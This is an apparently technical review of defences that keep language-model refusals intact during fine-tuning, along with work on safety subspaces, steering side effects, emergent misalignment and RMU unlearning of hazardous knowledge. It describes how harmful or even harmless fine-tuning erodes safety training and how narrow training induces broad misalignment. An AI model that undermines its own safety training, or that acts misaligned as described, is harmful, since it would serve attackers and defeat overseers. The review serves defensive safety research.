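The size of the effect varies widely. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 harmless examples, its harmful score averaged 52.5% over three tasks. But in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), LoRA training on harmless school mathematics raised the same model's score only from 2.4% to 8.8%. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA, safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then improved, for reasons they couldn't identify. Updating all the weights probably damages safety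 more than LoRA does, though the studies used different test prompts, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

Most tests of defences mix harmful examples into the training data. This is a harder problem, because the loss then rewards answering harmful requests.

### Using the difference between two models

Developers of open models often publish both a base model, which only predicts text, and an aligned version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, took the difference between the two as a guide to safety. For each weight matrix, their method, SafeLoRA, computes

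D = W_aligned − W_unaligned and C = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ

After ordinary LoRA training, the method compares the update ΔW with CΔW. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. It needs no training data, and it worked best when it changed about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

When D is square, as it is for the attention matrices that SafeLoRA edits in Llama-2-7B, the formula's inverse (DᵀD)⁻¹ exists only if D is invertible. In that case C simplifies to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues still report low harmfulness with this formula, perhaps because their matrices were close enough to singular for rounding errors to matter.

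SafeLoRA also has a faster version, C = DDᵀ/‖D‖, which did slightly better. It multiplies the part of the update along each output direction of D by σ²/‖D‖, where σ is the strength of D in that direction, so it isn't a projector. If D has only two such directions, with strengths 0.3 and 0.1, the factors are 0.28 and 0.03, and an update with equal parts along both loses about 80% of its length. If D were equally strong in 4,096 directions, the factor would be only ‖D‖/4,096. SafeLoRA may therefore work largely by undoing the fine-tuning in the layers it selects.

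In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea during training. They penalise the part of the update outside the alignment direction, using the term λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖². To justify this, they moved the weights of three models along different directions and measured how far each model could go before it became unsafe. The models stayed safe under moves 13 to 67 times as large along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from harmful examples. However, the second direction came from training meant to remove refusals, so it doesn't represent all the directions that AsFT penalises.

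AsFT penalises the part of an update that lies outside the alignment direction, which may amount to penalising the size of the whole update. Yang and colleagues found that the cosine with the alignment direction was about 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. Even at 0.0085, only 0.007% of an update's squared length lies along the alignment direction, so the penalty applies to nearly all of it. When they penalised only the part along the alignment direction, harmful scores stayed high, as expected if that part is close to zero. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖² at the same strength would show whether the direction matters.

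The tests used 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful, and rank-8 LoRA adapters. Averaged over four tasks with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful score was 35.5% after ordinary LoRA training, 14.5% with SafeLoRA and 6.9% with AsFT. Task performance was 63.1%, 62.2% and 65.6%, respectively. On news classification with only harmless data, however, the harmful score was just 2.4% without any defence, so a defence could lower it very little.

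### Protecting activations on harmful prompts

GuardSpace, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the model's activations to choose which parts of the weights to protect. It runs the original model on 520 harmful prompts, collects each layer's inputs X and computes C = XXᵀ. An SVD of WC, where W is the layer's weight matrix, ranks the components of W by how much they contribute on those prompts. An input direction that never appears in X gets a strength of zero, even if W amplifies it strongly. GuardSpace then multiplies by C⁻¹ to recover W, freezes all but the 128 weakest components, and uses those 128 to set the adapter's starting values, B₀ and A₀.

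The second step is the null-space projection derived earlier, with P computed from another 520 prompts. The layer's weights become

W − B₀A₀P + BAP

where training changes only B and A. At the start, the last two terms cancel. Outputs for inputs in the protected span then stay the same throughout training. The printed definition of P allows no threshold on the eigenvalues, but in practice the method presumably needs one, which would make the guarantee approximate.

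Each cell in the table gives Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score, then its accuracy on the new task. The first column of results averages over film-review sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and GSM8K, with 10% harmful training data. The other two columns are for GSM8K alone.

| Method | Three tasks, 10% harmful data | GSM8K, harmless data | GSM8K, 20% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 40.5% / 67.5% | 8.8% / 24.6% | 60.0% / 24.6% |
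| SafeLoRA | 17.6% / 64.7% | 8.8% / 24.6% | 40.8% / 24.0% |
| AsFT | 8.1% / 67.9% | 2.4% / 23.2% | 20.8% / 24.8% |
| GuardSpace | 2.4% / 69.8% | 2.8% / 26.0% | 2.4% / 24.4% |

On harmless data, SafeLoRA's scores are identical to LoRA's, which suggests that no layer fell below its threshold. GuardSpace matched the original model's harmful score of 2.4% in the first column and learned slightly more than LoRA. But nearly all the harmful scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 test prompts, so the gap between GuardSpace and AsFT on harmless data would be one answer. The three-task figures for the other methods are identical to those in *AsFT*, so Zhang and colleagues may not have rerun those methods.

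The projector was the main reason the harmful score stayed low. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, removing it raised the score from 3.6% to 52.0%, while replacing the special starting values with ordinary ones raised it only to 5.2%. The harmful score was 24.8% when the projector was built from 120 prompts, and 4% to 6% when it was built from more than about 220.

Zhang and colleagues' choice of prompts for building the projector made little difference. Their default set, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of sentence openings taken from web text, and it worked about as well as a set of explicit harmful requests. The projector might therefore protect how the model processes short prompts in general, including the processing that refusals depend on. Building a projector from harmless prompts would test this.

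Peng and colleagues' method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), adds an anchor to a similar projection. They trained an SAE on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the original model refused, and selected 100 latents that they consider critical to safety. At each training step, CWAC runs the current model on a batch of harmful prompts and penalises the squared change in these latents. This lets it detect damage to refusals directly, unlike CGR's anchor, which uses only the new task's inputs.

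Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on harmless data. The table gives the harmful score and task accuracy, averaged over the same three tasks as before.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% / 85.0% | 18.9% / 78.1% | 10.8% / 85.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% / 87.2% | 17.6% / 73.8% | 9.8% / 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% / 85.8% | 33.7% / 74.3% | 24.2% / 85.6% |
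| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% / 90.7% | 29.5% / 86.4% | 10.1% / 91.6% |

CWAC greatly reduced harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while AsFT lost 4 to 13 points. Absolute accuracies from the CWAC and AsFT experiments aren't directly comparable, because ordinary fine-tuning brought Llama-2-7B to 70.8% on GSM8K in the CWAC experiments and to 23.8% in the AsFT experiments. The 70.8% is surprisingly high, since even 100,000 mathematics examples brought a LLaMA-2 7B model to only 49.4% in Xiong and Xie's tests.

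Using both parts of CWAC, the projection and the anchor, worked better than using either alone on three of the four models, but not on Mistral. In a separate set of runs, Mistral's average harmful score was 19.3% with the projection alone, 31.9% with the anchor alone and 23.8% with both. Llama-2-7B scored 14.5% with the projection alone, 19.6% with the anchor alone and 12.8% with both, so adding the anchor to the projection helped slightly. Training the SAE took about 6.5 hours on one GPU, and computing the projectors took 18 minutes. After that, each pass through the data took less than 10% longer than in ordinary fine-tuning.

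### Anchoring the last hidden state

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) argues that most constraints inside a network leave too many other ways to learn the same behaviour. The researchers trained models on harmful examples while penalising either how far the weights moved from their original values or how much activations drifted across all layers. In both cases, refusals disappeared while the penalised quantity stayed almost constant. Many nearly perpendicular weight changes can remove refusal, so blocking a few known ones isn't enough.

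Their alternative, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), anchors the activation from which the model computes its next-token scores. For a small set of harmful prompts x, it adds

λ · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

to the task loss. Here h₀(x) and h(x) are the original and current activations at the prompt's last token, after the last layer. The score of a token t is h·w_t, where w_t is a fixed vector for that token. Moving h by δ therefore changes the gap between two tokens' scores by at most ‖δ‖ times the distance between their vectors.

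Suppose the output vector for a token that starts a refusal is (1, 0), the vector for one that starts an answer is (0, 1), and the final-layer activation is h = (2, 1). The refusal token's logit is 2 and the answer token's is 1, so h must shift by at least about 0.71 to reverse their order. An anchor at an earlier layer gives no such bound, because later layers can amplify a small shift or build the answer from other tokens' activations.

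Lu and colleagues tested SBR on Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, eight anchor prompts and 10% harmful training data. Averaged over four tasks, the harmful score was 70.7% and task performance was 78.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. With SBR, the figures were 5.7% and 78.2%, and training took about 7% longer. With the strongest competing defence they tested, which constrains the probabilities of the first few output tokens, the figures were 25.1% and 76.0%.

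The harmful score depended heavily on which layer held the anchor. On SST-2, it was 76.8% with the anchor at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. Lu and colleagues didn't test null-space projection, so these results don't count against it. GuardSpace constrains the updates in every layer it adapts, which makes it harder for changes in later layers to bypass the constraint.

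The bound applies only to the first token of the answer, since the anchored activation doesn't determine the tokens after it. SBR evidently relies on the model's tendency to continue a refusal once it has started one. It also relies on similarity between prompts, and a single anchor reduced the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6%. In the original model, the average squared distance from one anchor was 2.5 for other harmful requests and 6.8 for harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs were all film-review examples, so their format may explain some of the gap. A harmless question that sounds dangerous might lie much closer to the anchor, and none of the four tasks was designed to test this.

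All of these defences have limits when someone deliberately trains on harmful data. CWAC's harmful score on SST-2 rose from 10.5% to 30.8% as the share of harmful examples rose from 5% to 50%. SBR was more stable, staying at about 10% or below on three models with up to 30% harmful data. Lu and colleagues note that SBR doesn't address attacks that use only the prompt. These methods also work only if whoever runs the training applies them, so none protects a model whose weights an attacker can download and train freely.

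### Is there a separate subspace for safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the assumption behind many of these defences. They ran four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They derived candidate safety subspaces from two weight differences, one between the aligned and base models and one between the base model and a copy they trained only on safe responses. For each difference, they used an SVD to find the k strongest output directions, which form the columns of U. They split each later fine-tuning update ΔW into the part inside the subspace, UUᵀΔW, and the remainder, and tested the model with only one part applied.

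As controls, they used k random singular directions from the same difference and k directions from a random matrix.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned models separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. For both kinds of update, the share of squared length that remained grew in proportion to k and matched the controls, so neither kind was concentrated in the supposed safety directions. But keeping the leading directions preserved more mathematics ability and more harmfulness than keeping random ones, though the differences were modest. When they kept 75% of the directions in Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66 for the leading directions and about 3.55 for the controls.

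In the second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the subspace's leading directions from the update to see whether this would remove the harmful behaviour. Mathematics accuracy and harmfulness both fell. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so choosing the alignment directions made the trade-off worse. The size of this effect is uncertain because the caption of the accompanying table describes the opposite projection, and the table's scores rise where the text describes them as falling.

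The third experiment looked for any shared safety directions by comparing the leading subspaces of different updates. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold perpendicular unit vectors for two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap measure is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. The strongest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates in the aligned models, and between the mathematics and safety updates in the safety-tuned models. If safety had its own subspace, the updates from harmful training and safety training should overlap most, since they change the same behaviour in opposite directions. However, the aligned-model result could also arise because the mathematics and harmful updates started from the same weights, whereas the alignment update started from the base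 model and involved much broader training.

In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The leading subspaces of the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with that of the mathematics prompts. They conclude that harmful prompts have no distinct linear region, but overlap between leading subspaces can't establish that. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the two kinds of prompt have identical leading subspaces, yet the third coordinate separates them perfectly.

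In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained three models to refuse, using 4,000 attempts to get around safety training, each paired with a safe response. With LoRA, the success rate of a separate set of attacks fell from 40.1% to 7.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 70.4% to 69.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 18.3% to 0.5% and MMLU accuracy fell by one point. Training all the weights on the same data almost eliminated successful attacks but reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy from 54.5% to 9.3%, and the model often refused harmless requests. On Mistral-7B, even LoRA lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.5 points.

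Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to its update being largely orthogonal to the subspace of the original weights. They also found it to be more orthogonal than updates for code or finance.

The two findings are compatible because Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the original weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compare it with updates for other tasks. Suppose the original weights write mainly along (1, 0), and safety training writes along (0, 1). A later task update can also write along (0, 1) and overwrite the safety update, even though both are perpendicular to the original direction. So refusals that were added without harming other abilities may still be lost in the next round of training. RPSFT may have done so little for the safety scores of the Qwen models partly because it protects the strongest directions of the weights, and the safety update can lie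 outside them.

Ponkshe and colleagues' weight experiments are most relevant to SafeLoRA and AsFT, which rely on the same kind of weight difference. The first experiment suggests that, for updates of the same size, keeping the leading alignment directions is worse for safety than keeping random ones. SafeLoRA could still reduce harmfulness by shrinking the update, but this would tend to reduce learning too.

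GuardSpace, CWAC and SBR take their protected sets from activations on harmful prompts, as SAGE does with its refusal subspace, so the weight experiments don't test them. Only the fourth experiment is relevant, and it implies a drawback for these methods. If harmful and harmless prompts share their leading directions, a projector that protects one also restricts learning on the other. In the measurements above, this restriction was usually small. These methods can preserve refusals without isolating a safety subspace, because they only need to keep the model's responses to harmful prompts the same while still letting it learn the task.

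### Judging safety together with capability

A defence can look safe simply because the model has learned little of the new task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should choose training settings by performance on that task before comparing safety. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data, varying the adapter's rank, the layers it changed and the length of training. They tested each model on 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks.

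The table shows some of their results for LoRA and SafeLoRA. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions, and Science10k science questions with worked reasoning. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the percentage of harmful answers. The last two columns show the SafeLoRA run with the highest accuracy and the one with the fewest harmful answers.

| Model and task | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
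|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B, Science10k | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, ARC | 78.2% / 27.0% | 86.9% / 48.7% | 85.9% / 5.8% | 84.8% / 4.5% |

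SafeLoRA's results depend heavily on its settings. In the first row, the least harmful SafeLoRA run was 0.7 points safer than the most accurate one but lost most of what LoRA had learned. Across the 16 combinations of model and task, the most accurate SafeLoRA run gave fewer harmful answers than LoRA in 11 and was less accurate in 11. It was better than LoRA on both measures for Qwen-3-4B on GSM8K and worse on both for Qwen-3-8B on Science10k.

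The ARC result is misleading. Training on multiple-choice questions taught the Qwen models to reply with a single letter, even to harmful requests, and the classifier judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Part of SafeLoRA's apparent 43-point gain therefore came from restoring coherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of a model's answers alongside its safety scores, so that readers can spot such cases.

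Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can also depend on the safety test. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one benchmark and more on another. During training, Llama-3.2-1B's share of harmful answers often fell while the share of requests it complied with rose.

The same problem may affect the other defences' results. The tests of AsFT, GuardSpace, CWAC and SBR include SST-2 and AG News, which also train a model to give very short answers. If an unprotected model replies to a harmful request with "positive" and the classifier judges that unsafe, the harmful score overstates the damage from fine-tuning and the benefit of the defence. This error is less likely to affect the GSM8K results, because that task requires written solutions.

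## What else changes when one feature is held or pushed?

Because of superposition, holding one feature in place or pushing it up or down can move others too. Within a single layer, how much another feature moves depends on the angle between the two features' directions.

### What overlap costs

Let u and v be the unit directions of two features and c their cosine. Removing everything along u turns v into v − cu, whose squared length is

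‖v − cu‖² = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

Removing one feature's direction also deletes a fraction c² of the second feature's squared length, where c is the cosine between their directions. This is 1% for a cosine of 0.1 and 25% for a cosine of 0.5. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the cosines between directions for five personality traits range from −0.55 to 0.68, and at 0.68, removing one trait's direction deletes nearly half of the other's squared length. Forcing the directions to be perpendicular made them much less effective at changing their traits.

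Pushing a feature is more sensitive to small overlaps than removing it, because the read-out along v changes in proportion to c under a push and to c² under removal. When the cosine c is 0.1, the second feature's read-out changes by a tenth of the push.

Small overlaps also add up, as they do for projected updates. Protecting fifty mutually perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.1 to v, deletes half of v's squared length. If the protected directions overlap one another, the deleted fraction is aᵀG⁻¹a, where a is the vector of their cosines with v and G is the matrix of their cosines with one another. For two protected directions, each with a cosine of 0.3 to v, this fraction is 18% if they are perpendicular, 12% if the cosine between them is 0.5, and 36% if it is −0.5.

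### Overlap in the model, the examples or the training data

An overlap measured between two traits may come from the examples used to estimate their directions. Researchers often estimate a trait's direction as a difference of means, which picks up a second trait if the examples mix the two. Suppose a model represents sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, along (1, 0) and warmth along (0, 1). If the sycophantic examples are also warmer by 0.5 on average, the estimated sycophancy direction is (1, 0.5). Its cosine with warmth is 0.45, so removing the estimated direction deletes 20% of the squared length of warmth, even though the two traits are perpendicular in the model.

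In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found this problem with the same two traits. Steering a model away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding the warmth direction at the same time brought warmth back only to 30.0. They then gave each trait its own coordinate, which they could change without changing the other's, and warmth reached 42.0 with no change in sycophancy. Hardly any of their examples were warm without being sycophantic, and the researchers suspect that some examples designed to show one trait showed both.

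A direction can have its intended effect without being the right one, because many directions can have that effect and their side effects may differ. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding random perpendicular components to directions for formality, politeness and sentiment, which changed the intended effect by only about 0.1 standard deviations on average.

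Fine-tuning data can cause side effects too. If the examples for one trait also shift a second behaviour, any method that interferes with learning from those examples will also change the second behaviour, whatever the angle between the directions for the two.

Researchers disagree about how much of the side effect is explained by overlap between directions, and the best evidence comes from steering models while they run. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, added trait directions to six chat models as they answered harmful requests. In the setting with the clearest effects, a direction's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on harmful answers in five of the models. However, the printed statistics imply only about nine directions per model. To test whether the overlap caused the effects,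 the researchers subtracted each direction's component along the refusal direction. The effects in those five models shrank by only 15% to 25% on average.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found a much weaker link. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007. The cosine between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation, and a direction's cosine with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its effect on refusal. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement, because Li and colleagues' figure is for requests designed to get around refusals, while Ong and colleagues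 used mostly ordinary requests.

The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so no cosine could have predicted all of Ong and colleagues' results. Where steering towards each member of a pair significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

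Pushing one behaviour can change another even when the two pushes are perpendicular. This can happen if the direction that pushes a behaviour differs from the one that later layers read. Suppose the pushes for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but later layers read A along (1, −0.5) and B along (0.5, 1). Pushing A then raises B by 0.5, and pushing B lowers A by 0.5. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result in a real model. The cosines between directions for five traits were at most 0.086, yet steering one trait still changed others.

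### Adding a trait so that the weights need not learn it

*Preventative steering* pushes a feature during fine-tuning by adding a trait's direction to the residual stream, so that the weights need not learn the trait. The direction is removed after training. Suppose fitting the examples requires a trait strength of 3 and the original model has a strength of 1. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights have to supply the other 2. If the added direction supplies 2, the weights don't need to change the trait, and its strength returns to 1 when the direction is removed. If the direction supplies 3, the weights learn to subtract 1, and the final strength is 0.

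The same reasoning applies to any other behaviour the direction affects. If the training data weaken refusal and the added direction weakens it too, the weights need to change less, and the finished model may refuse more often than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tested for some side effects by teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 new facts. Training raised accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. Preventative steering returned hallucination to its original level, with accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the hallucination direction while the fine-tuned model answered, strongly enough to reduce hallucination equally, lowered accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering also preserved MMLU accuracy. They didn't measure refusal.

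In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination while adding the trait's direction at one layer. They varied the strength from 0, which is ordinary fine-tuning, to 3 in steps of 0.25. To test safety, they used HarmBench and StrongREJECT to measure how far harmful requests succeed, and XSTest to measure how often a model complies with unsafe prompts. The table gives HarmBench attack success at strengths 0 and 3, and how strongly the model still showed the trait at strength 3.

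| Trait and model | Attack success, strength 0 | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

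Steering on hallucination greatly reduced attack success on all three models, while the hallucination rate stayed at 70% or more. Most of the reduction came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination rate was still above 96%. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep of strengths and the answers stayed coherent, so testing only general ability would not have revealed the change in refusal.

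Tang and colleagues infer that the hallucination direction acts more strongly on refusal than on hallucination. The comparison is uneven, because a trait score near 100% may not drop until the trait has weakened considerably. They also point out that the hallucination data had already weakened refusal. At steering strength 0, attack success on Llama was 61% after training on the hallucination data and 8% after training on the sycophancy data, and the gaps on the two Qwen models were 52 and 43 points. Much of steering's effect may have come from counteracting this loss of refusal. It's unclear whether steering did more, because they report no safety scores for the original models.

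The sycophancy results are much less certain. All the HarmBench percentages given to one decimal place fit a set of 159 prompts. If that was the size, harmful answers on Llama rose from 13 to 19, which could easily be chance. Each result comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals. The benchmark scores also moved in opposite directions. On Llama, XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% as HarmBench attack success rose. On Qwen2.5-14B, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61% while XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

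Hallucination steering had large effects, but they didn't extend to every kind of unsafe request. HarmBench attack success approached zero on both Qwen models, but XSTest compliance levelled off at 25–30% on the smaller model and 37–43% on the larger.

### Side effects of other interventions during training

Tang and colleagues didn't train with a random direction of the same length, so their results can't rule out that any disturbance of that size would change refusal. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, ran such a control for a related method. They trained a LoRA adapter on an unwanted trait, froze it and kept it attached to the model while training a second adapter on the task, then discarded the first. A random adapter of the same size gave results similar to ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but it also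 reduced the wanted one.

In Riché and colleagues' training data, a wanted and an unwanted trait always appeared together, so a method couldn't succeed just by preventing learning. In one of nine setups, the examples were answers in French that gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. Across the setups, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often retained less of the wanted one, though the confidence intervals on the averages were wide.

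The last example involves *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent this by constraining individual SAE features. They chose 20 features that could induce misalignment in the original Llama-3.1-8B and reduce it in a misaligned copy. They then fine-tuned the original to give bad advice in one field at a time, penalising only changes in these features towards misalignment.

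Averaged over six fields, the penalty reduced misalignment on unrelated prompts by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14%. These side effects depended on the penalty's strength. With training on financial advice, a very strong penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. With all the layers after the penalised one frozen, the penalty cut misalignment from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its level without the penalty.

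Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, but this is a weak control. The SAE has about 131,000 latents and few are active at once, so the penalty probably had little to act on. Penalising the 20 latents that had changed most in the misaligned model, a fairer comparison, only partially reduced misalignment. Penalising larger sets generally reduced misalignment further but hurt performance on the task, although one set of 42 did better than the original 20 on both.

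When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. They repeated their selection procedure on the resulting model and found new latents at the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising the old and new latents together kept misalignment lower. Measuring after only one pass can therefore overstate how well a method prevents a behaviour from changing.

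### How to test precision

A test of precision should compare the intervention with the original model, with ordinary fine-tuning and with a random intervention of the same size. For any behaviour, let x₀ be the original model's score, x_F the score after ordinary fine-tuning and x_M the score with the method. Then

(x_F − x_M) / (x_F − x₀)

is the share of fine-tuning's effect that the method prevented. Riché and colleagues use this measure for the unwanted trait, but it is just as useful for side effects. On Llama, hallucination steering lowered attack success from 61% to 22%. If the original model's rate had been 20%, the share would be 0.95, meaning that steering almost exactly preserved refusal. If the original rate had been 50%, the share would be 3.5, and the model would refuse far more than it did before fine-tuning.

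The difference between x_M and the score with a random intervention shows how much of the effect depends on the chosen direction. But a random direction overlaps very little with any particular feature, so a direction for an unrelated trait is a useful second control. Researchers should also compare methods when they produce the same amount of the intended effect, as with defences of refusal.

The test should cover several behaviours that the intervention isn't meant to affect. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour they measured, so testing a fixed panel of sensitive behaviours would probably reveal many of the largest side effects. With 67 behaviours and a 5% significance threshold, about three would appear to change by chance, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. Each behaviour also needs more than one benchmark. Sycophancy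 steering on Qwen2.5-14B produced no net change in safety on HarmBench but a 17-point increase in unsafe compliance on XSTest.

In *Preventative Steering Has Advantages over Inoculation*, Samyani and colleagues (2026) compared preventative steering with *inoculation prompting*, which asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts. They reported that both methods completely prevented emergent misalignment in two experiments, where the rates without them were 1.4% and 2.6%. A commenter objected that eight test questions were too few to establish such small effects, however many answers were sampled for each. The commenter also asked whether fine-tuning had changed the models' willingness to refuse, which could have distorted the comparison when the test prompts requested the unwanted trait.

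## Can one capability be removed while the rest is kept?

Removing a capability reverses the roles in protection. The methods so far let a new task change the model and hold a chosen set of representations in place. *Unlearning* changes a chosen set on purpose and tries to hold everything else in place. Most methods use a *forget set* of text on the unwanted topic, a *retain set* of other text, and a loss with one term for each:

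L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Unlearning has mainly been applied to hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. It aims to remove that knowledge from the model, because a model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge, and anyone who gets around the refusal can use it.

### Pushing activations towards a random vector

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it, which later work often uses as a baseline. The test includes 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on computer security, each with four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but leave out the most sensitive details.

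The method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), compares activations at one fairly early layer with two different targets:

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set

Here h₀(t) and h(t) are the original and current activations, u is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training, and c sets the target's length. The retain term penalizes changes to the whole activation vector, as LDIFS does, but at a single layer and on Wikipedia text. Training changes only the feed-forward weights of that layer and the two before it.

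Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. A token on the unwanted topic with activation (2, 1) then has a forget loss of (2 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 65. The loss reaches zero only when every such token has the activation (6, 8), regardless of the text. These activations would then give later layers no way to distinguish questions on the topic, and the example token's activation would be more than four times its original length.

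The method's effect appears to depend mostly on the target's length. An earlier version pushed activations along a carefully chosen direction, but random targets of the same length worked just as well. However, Li and colleagues drew every entry of u from between 0 and 1, which gives any two of these random vectors a cosine of about 0.75, so they tested only a narrow range of directions.

The table shows accuracy on the two hazardous subjects and MMLU, then the MT-Bench score for conversation. Each cell gives the original model's result, then the result after RMU.

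| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% / 31.2% | 44.0% / 28.2% | 58.1% / 57.1% | 7.33 / 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% / 30.7% | 49.7% / 29.0% | 72.6% / 70.6% | 7.65 / 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% / 34.0% | 52.0% / 30.8% | 68.2% / 67.1% | 8.30 / 8.17 |

RMU removed most of the measurable knowledge and lowered MMLU by one or two points. Three older methods left Zephyr's biology score at 43.8% or higher and lowered MMLU by 7 to 17 points. The removal also extended beyond the published questions, since accuracy fell by a similar amount on 122 biology questions that the researchers had withheld as too sensitive.

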